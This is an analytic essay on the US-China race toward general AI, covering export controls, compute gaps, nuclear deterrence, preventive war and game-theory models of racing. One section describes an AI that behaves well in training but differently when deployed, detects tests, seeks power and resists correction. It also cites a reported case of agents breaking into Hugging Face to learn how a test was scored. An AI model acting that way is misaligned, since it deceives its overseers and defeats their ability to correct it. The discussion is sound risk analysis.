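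If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, around 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China produced would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, far fewer than Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

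Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* is more hopeful for China and forecasts that Chinese AI chips will reach "escape velocity" in 2027 or 2028. It emphasises revenue, citing a rise in Huawei's AI chip sales from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because an industry can become large, profitable and independent while producing a small fraction of the compute that Nvidia does.

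Comparisons of arithmetic power also overstate Nvidia's lead somewhat for work that depends on moving data, such as answering users' requests. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's share in 2028 would be about 3%. Huawei is also good at connecting large numbers of chips, and plans a system of 8,192 for late 2026 and one of 15,488 a year later.

Software gives Chinese developers a reason to stay with Nvidia. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete the run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode (2026), it intends to use them to run models for customers and has no current plans to train on them.

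### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and builds new capacity much faster. American companies often wait years to connect to the grid. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permits and political opposition among the reasons the American lead is fragile.

Cheap power also makes weak chips more tolerable. Horinger's chips provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents and use 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.5 kilowatts per chip at Colossus in 2025. The real difference is probably larger, because Horinger's figure seems to leave out cooling.

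But China will run short of chips long before it runs short of electricity. DeepSeek's planned site would use about a gigawatt, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At Horinger's rate, a gigawatt would power about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. China's advantage in electricity would matter more if American companies had chips they couldn't power, or if Chinese factories could make good chips in bulk.

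### Turning a shortage into a delay

A simple calculation converts a shortage of chips into a delay in years. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently developers' methods use it. Suppose a leader has D times the effective compute of a follower, and the follower's grows by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = D. This gives t = ln D / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm.

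A common assumption is 5-fold annual growth from hardware and 3-fold from better methods, or 15-fold together. At that rate, a 5-fold deficit in computing power means a delay of ln 5 / ln 15 years, or about seven months. Epoch AI's newest hardware figure is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 for the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide. The 3-fold figure for methods is older and quite uncertain, but there is no obviously better one. Combining it with the 2.5-fold hardware figure gives 7.5-fold annual growth and a delay of about ten months.

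| Deficit | 15-fold growth | 7.5-fold growth | Better methods only (3-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| 7.2-fold (the two countries' shares since 2022) | 9 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| 16-fold (their top developers) | 12 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 100-fold (Nvidia against Huawei in 2028, with only Chinese memory) | 20 months | 27 months | 50 months |

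The last column describes a follower that can't get any more chips and has to rely on better methods. A strict embargo would therefore both enlarge the deficit and slow the growth that would make up for it. But the delay rises only slowly with the deficit. If growth stayed the same, going from a 5-fold deficit to a 100-fold one would less than triple the delay.

Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, less than most of the table suggests. Distillation and published research probably explain much of the difference. The calculation assumes that each country's best developer gets a fixed share of its chips, so it would overstate the delay if Beijing pooled China's chips. But if AI systems took over AI research, compute would also determine how many automated researchers each side could run, and the side with fewer chips would fall behind on methods too.

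### Buying time or speeding up China's industry

The evidence is strongest for the controls on equipment and memory. Huawei's two main bottlenecks are things that Washington restricts, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Investors also seem to think that access matters. On the day after the November 2026 rule, shares in MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5% and those in Zhipu by as much as 6.8%. SMIC's shares rose by up to 9% because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. That day's trading supported both the claim that the controls hold back China's AI developers and the claim that they help its chipmakers.

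It is harder to say how much of the whole gap the controls explain. The largest Chinese companies spend about a tenth as much as their American rivals, so they would have far fewer chips even without the controls. They might spend more if they could buy better chips, but Beijing has twice turned down some of what Washington was willing to sell. The Institute for Progress says every H200 sold to China deprives the United States of more compute than China gains, because the same scarce factory capacity could make better chips for Americans, though this is true only while the factories are full.

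Critics of the controls argue that they have given China's chip industry customers it could not otherwise have won. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of new AI computing power in China, which Epoch AI attributes to the halt in sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. A Hugging Face article argues that the bans made it rational for Chinese researchers to look beyond Nvidia first. The chip shortage has also pushed Chinese developers towards methods that need less computing power, such as activating only part of a large model for each word.

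China wanted its own chips long before the American export controls of October 2022, and set up its main chip fund in 2014. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to favour Chinese chips whatever Washington sells. Beijing's limits on Nvidia's H20 and H200 support this, although years of American restrictions may have taught it not to rely on Nvidia. The argument that export controls push China towards self-reliance is stronger against bans on finished chips than against bans on equipment, because chip bans give Huawei customers. Without advanced chipmaking machines, Huawei can't supply those customers.

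There is also good evidence that Beijing sees the US controls as containment. In November 2026 its foreign ministry accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, and George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told reporters that Beijing was watching for a shift from "strategic stability to strategic containment", according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. A government might say such things whether or not it believed them. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 are stronger evidence because they put its own trade at risk. They covered materials for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses, Asia Financial's *China Curbs Rare Earth Exports to Defence Firms, Chipmakers* reported. American analysts sometimes confirm Beijing's suspicion. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says the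 US controls are primarily about the pursuit of advanced AI, not semiconductors.

China's resentment of US export controls has so far led to subsidies, import limits and trade retaliation, not to any visible crash programme for general AI. Whether the controls are worth provoking this response depends heavily on when general AI arrives. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so if general AI comes before then, the controls will have applied when they mattered most. If it takes until the 2040s, China may by then have a chip industry that Washington can no longer restrict.

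## What the first state to reach general AI would gain

Export controls that delay China by a year or two are worth a lot if the first state to reach general AI gains lasting power over the others, but much less if the others get there later and are no weaker for it.

The most a state could gain by reaching general AI first is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as a lead big enough "to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely, so a state that held such a lead for only six months would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one.

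Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay contains the best-known argument that general AI would bring such an advantage. It has four premises:

1. General AI leads quickly to superintelligence.
2. A lead of months therefore becomes a gap worth years of progress.
3. That gap gives the leader military means that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
4. The leader can build and use those means before the rivals catch up.

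If any of these fails, coming first might still bring wealth and better weapons. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that losing would be far less frightening, because the winner could not dominate everyone else and the others might catch up.

### From months to years

Many AI researchers take the first premise seriously. In the 2023 expert survey, more than half of respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Their answers are opinions about something nobody has seen, and they have no special knowledge of how fast factories or drug trials can change.

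The first premise requires only the companies that do AI research to adopt general AI. It could therefore hold even if new technology spreads slowly, which is the usual objection. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects large economies and armies to need more than a few years to adopt general AI widely. A better objection is that automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and would have to share them.

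A tenfold speed-up in research would turn a six-month lead into five years of progress at the old pace. But if the follower's research speeds up just as much once it reaches the same point, it will still be only six months behind. The leader's advantage would last longer if the follower had too few chips to speed up as much, and Chinese developers are short of chips.

Espionage could shorten the first state's lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, weighs the possibility that Chinese spies would gain access to American projects. Some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite think spying could make any lead fleeting. But theft would help less if progress were very fast. If it were ten times as fast as today, a stolen model six weeks old would be the equivalent of more than a year out of date now, though it might still be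 good enough to start automating the thief's own research.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a country's ability to destroy its attacker even after being hit first. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit this ability with a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Aschenbrenner suggests several ways superintelligence might remove that ability, including sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones that disable weapons on the ground, and much better missile defence. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army in weeks. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's lead was several times the five years in the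 example above.

In the same RAND collection, Stanford political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case against the third premise. To cancel a deterrent, he argues, a state must either destroy practically all the other side's nuclear weapons or build a nearly perfect defence against them. To destroy them, it would have to find submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores, then hit them all at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions.

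Destroying every one of a country's launchers is demanding. If a country has 100 separate launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to about 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance that at least one launcher survives. These figures hold only if the outcomes are independent. A single hidden flaw in the attacker's plan could let many launchers survive, while a successful attack on the command system could stop many from firing.

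The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon suggests using decoys, isolating command systems more strictly from outside networks, and choosing routes by something like a coin toss, which no intelligence can predict without physical information it lacks. If sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, China could put its missile submarines in Qinghai Lake and the United States could put its own in Lake Superior. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along drug traffickers' routes. Some of these measures are frightening in themselves, and Fearon accepts that a scramble to restore deterrence could be dangerous.

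Fearon uses North Korea to show what even a modest nuclear arsenal can do. The country has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Washington can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. On this view, a country that general AI had made vastly richer would still be unable to conquer China.

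Rendall and colleagues reply that humans may be in no position to judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. They suggest that asking the question might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against treating a list of human countermeasures as proof, but it is also an argument that no evidence could refute. Fearon objects that if people may imagine any power that physics allows, there are endless threats and no sensible way to choose between policies. He concedes that near-universal mind control would defeat his case, though he finds it fanciful.

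A stronger reply is that a defender that noticed the danger late might not have the years it takes to build new submarines. Fearon himself says that delays could matter, especially for conventional forces. China would also be easier to disarm than the United States or Russia. By the usual outside estimates, it had at least 600 warheads in 2025, while each of them had several thousand. So the third premise is somewhat more plausible for an American lead than for a Chinese one, although American strategists usually worry about a Chinese lead.

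But the leader would face delays too, because it would have to turn even a brilliant weapon design into factories, trained units and working supply lines before its rival caught up. Cyberattacks are the exception because they need few factories. Fearon thinks that a state able to find every intruder in its own systems while crippling its rival's could gain a great deal, at least for a short time. To remove the rival's nuclear arsenal permanently, though, it would have to follow the cyberattack with physical strikes or overthrow the rival's government.

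A complete victory over a well-prepared nuclear power therefore looks unlikely. Patell and Guest also doubt it, because so many technical conditions would have to be met at once. A large but limited gain is much more plausible. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI that greatly improved the targeting of conventional missiles could help China attack American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan.

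### If the winner is a dictatorship

Some supporters of racing worry less about losing a war than about who would rule afterwards. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has called Chinese "global AI dominance" the greatest single risk from AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the fear that an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage could spread human rights abuses, end free elections and make its control of populations permanent.

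Dictatorships have so far depended on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A government that used AI systems for these jobs would have much less to fear from a mutiny or a general strike, and could watch everyone all the time. It could use these systems to make its rule at home permanent without conquering the world. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing to build general AI, call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable.

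Some writers also warn that an American monopoly could produce dictators inside the United States. A president, a general or the head of a company might build a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. Fearon cites research on coups of this kind. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists damage to liberal democracy among the dangers of racing itself. A secret national project would give very few people immense power, and courts, legislatures and journalists would have little chance to check it.

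Americans can vote out their government and sue it, while the Chinese Communist Party allows no opposition party to compete for power, so someone could reasonably prefer an American lead. That preference depends on American institutions still working when general AI arrives. If the United States had to weaken those institutions to win, there would be less reason to prefer its victory. People in other countries might not want either state to have such power.

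### Attacking before it is too late

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. If Beijing believed that American developers were about to give Washington a decisive advantage, attacking now might seem safer than waiting. That belief would be enough to cause the war, even if Fearon were right that the advantage could never exist.

Washington could promise not to use its power in this way, but Patell and Guest explain why Beijing might not believe it. American restraint today would be weak evidence of how the country would behave once no rival could hurt it. Even if one president made the promise sincerely, the next might not keep it. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest still think some reassurance is possible, because Beijing would only need enough doubt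 about the danger to make war look worse than waiting.

The most systematic study of the problem comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for how the pressure to strike first might lead to war. The newsletter Import AI, quoting the final report, gives four things that matter:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, including its size, speed and permanence
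- how well a preventive attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Burdette and Demelash concluded that war was unlikely, but that states were more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on general AI than to prevent one. This is surprising, because most commentators expect the side that is falling behind to strike. The reason is probably that a state with general AI knows how useful it is and may have new means of attack, while its rival would be risking nuclear war over a technology it had never seen. Winning the race might therefore not remove the danger of war, because the winner might be tempted to attack the runner-up. These judgements come from reasoning about scenarios, and there is no record of comparable cases from which to calculate a rate.

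Rendall and colleagues suggest that scepticism currently reduces the risk of a preventive attack, because leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. That could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Import AI adds that experts who persuade governments to take powerful AI seriously may therefore also make a preventive attack more likely.

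Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, draws the opposite lesson about speed. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long uncertain period before general AI arrives, when each side can misjudge how close the other is, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Her argument depends heavily on the race being open, but states that race for military power usually become more secretive.

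### Sabotage as a deterrent

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang (2025) propose using rival states' temptation to attack as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If any state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt.

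Hendrycks and his co-authors think data centres are already vulnerable enough for such threats to work. Their plan is attractive because neither side has to trust the other or sign anything. It would also give both a reason to avoid the most provocative projects while continuing ordinary AI development.

RAND researchers have been among the plan's main critics. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of them, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. This last difficulty separates MAIM from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, based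 on what it thought another country's AI might soon be able to do.

Covert sabotage seems more credible than bombing, but a developer can restore a damaged model from a backup, so the attacker would have to succeed repeatedly. Covert attacks also make deterrence harder, because the victim may not know whom to punish or may blame the wrong country. IAPS notes that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it has no other way to compete. The threat of sabotage could still slow a project and make its owners spend more on security, but it seems too unreliable to be the main thing preventing a bid for dominance.

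In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on surviving whatever happens rather than on stopping such a bid. It would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter its enemies' AI weapons. If Fearon is right about nuclear forces, this is considerably safer than attacking a rival's data centres, and useful whoever reaches general AI first.

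### Taiwan

China could damage American AI without attacking American territory by blockading Taiwan. Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips that American developers use, and China claims the island. A blockade would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, because export controls already keep Chinese companies from buying most of these chips. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan becomes a war.

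The dependence also gives both sides reasons for caution. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, many of which they rent abroad, and a war would cut off much of China's trade. Capturing the factories would probably gain China little, because they need constant supplies and servicing from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. A blockade would not erase the American lead at once, because developers would keep the millions of chips they already had and would just add to them more slowly. An attack on Taiwan for the sake of AI would therefore make sense only to a government that thought it was losing the race and that general AI was a few years away rather than a few months.

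### A race that nobody wins

All of this assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Rendall and colleagues explain how a race could end with neither state winning and the AI system in charge.

Their reasoning starts with how AI is trained. Developers reward a system for doing what they want, but they can't see why it does it, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. A system might behave well in training and differently once in use, and current models can often detect when they are being tested. A system can achieve nearly any aim more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so one with the wrong aims would have a reason to seek power and resist correction. If it were far more capable than humans, it would probably succeed. It would not need to be conscious or hostile to do so.

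Racing makes losing control of general AI more likely. It leaves less time to learn how to control the system and draws money and staff away from safety research. Secrecy makes it harder for the two countries to work together, and the most reckless developer may reach general AI first. Aschenbrenner responds that the leader could use part of its lead to work on safety. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials would instead accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind.

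The main objection is that this danger is speculative, while China is an existing rival with an army. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that nobody knows whether general AI is possible or whether humans could control it. Fearon doubts that it helps to define superintelligence as something nobody can yet conceive of, and says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves. Even experts who worry about loss of control disagree widely about how likely it is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large threat to human survival or that it posed none.

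Existing systems provide some evidence. Rendall and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident shows AI systems breaking rules in pursuit of a reward, which is the first part of the argument. It doesn't show a system seeking lasting power, and the agents were far from superintelligent.

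The objection that loss of control is hypothetical also applies to the race argument. Although China is a real rival, a Chinese superintelligence that could cancel the American nuclear deterrent is as hypothetical as one that escapes control. Both scenarios require superintelligence to arrive and be overwhelmingly powerful. Someone who dismisses loss of control because nobody has seen superintelligence should dismiss the decisive advantage too. A person can consistently fear only the advantage, but they need a separate reason to think that a system able to defeat a nuclear power would reliably obey its makers.

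No government would benefit if its rival lost control of a general AI system. Rendall and colleagues therefore want states to share methods for keeping AI under control, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a system that obeys its makers is more useful to them, so an American official might hesitate to give Beijing a safety method that would also strengthen its army.

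## Mathematical models of a race between rivals

If the United States speeds up its work on general AI, China might speed up too, or it might decide that it can't win and stop trying. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to work out which response would make sense for a government with given aims. Such models can show what Washington and Beijing would have to want and believe for racing to be sensible, but not what either government actually wants.

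### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

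In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ:

1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower has to go slightly below s − Δ.
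2. A follower that overtakes succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ, so that is its expected payoff.
3. A follower that lets the leader win gets 1 − e if the leader succeeds, which has probability s. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. It therefore overtakes if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader would lose if it were any safer than Δ/e, and since it wins at that level, it has no reason to be less safe. So it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e, which is the formula in the paper. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team could do better by changing only its own choice.

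Capability is measured so that a team would gain one unit by dropping every precaution. If e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.25 units, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. The follower keeps its safety level at 0.25, just low enough to win if the leader takes any more care.

Suppose the leader wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.1. It chooses s = 0.2 and still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If it instead believed that its lead was 0.5, it would take every precaution, and the follower could overtake it with safety just under 0.75. The leader would lose the race, but the chance of disaster would be only about 25%. In this model, exaggerating a rival's progress is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it, although people who exaggerate often think they are erring on the side of caution.

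### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know less. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in skill matter much more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
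|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the safest condition is the one in which teams don't know whether they are ahead. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to cut them. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. This is less true today, because developers can predict fairly well how much their systems will improve with more compute.

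Extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal to winning. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If d is 0.25, that state wins 62% of the time when m is 2, 82% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the paper's equations reduce to the formula s = Δ/e.

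More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states can see each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and ease off the race, while others find that they are nearly level and drop their precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

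This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument that a more open race would be safer. She would be right if luck played a large part. But if a lead of a few months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, a race that is both open and close is the most dangerous kind. Secrecy also has a drawback, because states that hide their capabilities will find it harder to trust each other enough to make an agreement.

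### Two states and one decision

A simpler game shows when an agreement could hold. Two equally capable states each decide whether to race or hold back. If neither races, general AI still arrives, with a 10% chance of disaster. If at least one races, the chance of disaster is 20%. A state that races alone has an 80% chance of winning; otherwise each state has a 50% chance. The payoffs are the same as before, with 1 for a safe win, 1 − e for a rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster.

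With e at 0.5, a state that races alone can expect 0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72. The first 0.8 is the chance of avoiding disaster, and the bracket averages over winning and losing. The other payoffs come from the same sum:

| Outcome for one state | Payoff if e = 0.5 | Payoff if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 0.72 | 0.768 |
| Neither races | 0.675 | 0.81 |
| Both race | 0.6 | 0.72 |
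| Only the rival races | 0.48 | 0.672 |

When e is 0.5, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 0.72 by racing and 0.675 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 0.6 by racing and 0.48 by holding back. So both race and get 0.6, although each would get 0.675 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

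When e is 0.2, a state still does better to race if its rival races. But if the rival holds back, the state prefers to hold back too, because its payoff is then 0.81 rather than 0.768. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Neither side wants to cheat on an agreement, but each needs to believe that the other is at least 53% likely to hold back.

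The game changes from one kind to the other when e is a little under 0.35. It also changes with e still at 0.5 if the chance of disaster from racing is above 25%, which is higher than the example assumes, because holding back then becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back. Two officials could therefore agree completely about how bad a Chinese victory would be and still disagree about whether a deal is possible, if one puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 30%.

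### Disagreement about which game it is

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of these numbers matters. They reject this model, and argue that a state should race only if it is certain that its rival will, and that it can influence whether its rival does.

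*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) derives a condition for whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Arriving first is worth A, arriving second is worth B, and both countries lose c if either of them accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the expected gain, before subtracting c, is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c and a coordination game if it is less.

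For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, accelerating gains a country 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. A shared cost of 2 would leave both countries racing, while a shared cost of 3 would make restraint stable. Despite the title of their paper, Abraham and her co-authors don't claim to know whether the two countries' situation favours racing or restraint. They say it depends on how Washington and Beijing judge the risks.

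Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that the race would then be an assurance game, because the risks of preventive war, loss of control and damage to democracy are great enough that a rational state would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected others to.

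Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against people who justify racing as necessary for survival, but less well against a government that wants supremacy for its own sake or thinks it could control the system while its rival could not. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to check. So far the two look hard to tell apart, because the companies that serve ordinary customers are also trying to build general AI, often in the same data centres.

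A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the bolder claim that a side can be better off under mutual restraint than if it alone builds superintelligence. In its model, if both sides hold back, nothing changes and the payoff is 0. If one side builds superintelligence, there is a probability q of a disaster worth −D; otherwise the builder gains W. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). Someone who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good should prefer mutual restraint once q passes 10%.

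In this model, unlike the two-state game above, the turning point doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. The difference comes from what "holding back" means. If restraint only slows the work, a restrained state can still lose, so its fear of losing tempts it to race. No state can lose while all of them keep an agreement not to build the system. A verified ban could therefore be more stable than an agreement to go slowly, even though it restricts states more.

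Fear of losing still matters in the ban model, because it raises the level of trust a state needs in its rival before holding back. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and q is 20%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71% confident. The forum post is right that a terrible rival doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, but such a rival does make the agreement much harder to reach.

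*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, when two equal rivals have agreed to pause, one that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning from 50% to 95% if the technology is predictable (σ, the measure of uncertainty, is 0.05). If the technology is much less predictable (σ is 0.5), the chance rises only to 57%, because a country that doesn't know what to build gains little by cheating.

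### Races that last for years

A real race would involve many decisions over several years, which can make cooperation easier because each side can punish the other for cheating. But general AI might arrive at any time, and once it does there may be no later round in which to punish cheating.

Abraham and colleagues add this to their model. In each round, general AI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let C be what each earns if both keep to the normal pace, and F what one earns by accelerating alone. If countries choose a pace and stick to it, restraint is stable when

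(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The term in brackets is the net temptation to race for general AI. Its weight in the condition is one-ninth if general AI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 1 if the chance is 50%. So an agreement that holds while general AI seems far off could break down as the technology comes closer, even if neither government becomes more hostile.

The right-hand side is a more immediate problem. If the temptation is positive, C has to be larger than F, so a country must earn more from ordinary AI when both hold back than when it accelerates alone. That seems unlikely when the company with the best model tends to win customers. The condition is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate for good once the other does. Then, if general AI is far enough away, they only need to earn more when both hold back than when both race. But this threat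 only works if each country can detect the other's cheating.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, has a more pessimistic result for repeated play. It begins with a one-shot game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. The two RAND papers' results differ because they give the players different choices and rewards, and there is little evidence about which are more realistic.

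*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's readiness, rises at a steady rate below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms could move together at the speed of safety research, much as Amodei proposed in September 2026. But when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold can't sustain a joint pace indefinitely. Racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

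*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same model, which it attributes to Fudenberg and Koh, and reports that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Firms in the model also find it harder to keep to a common pace when they can hide their capabilities. Ignorance of each other's capabilities therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, even though it was found to be safest for rivals with no agreement.

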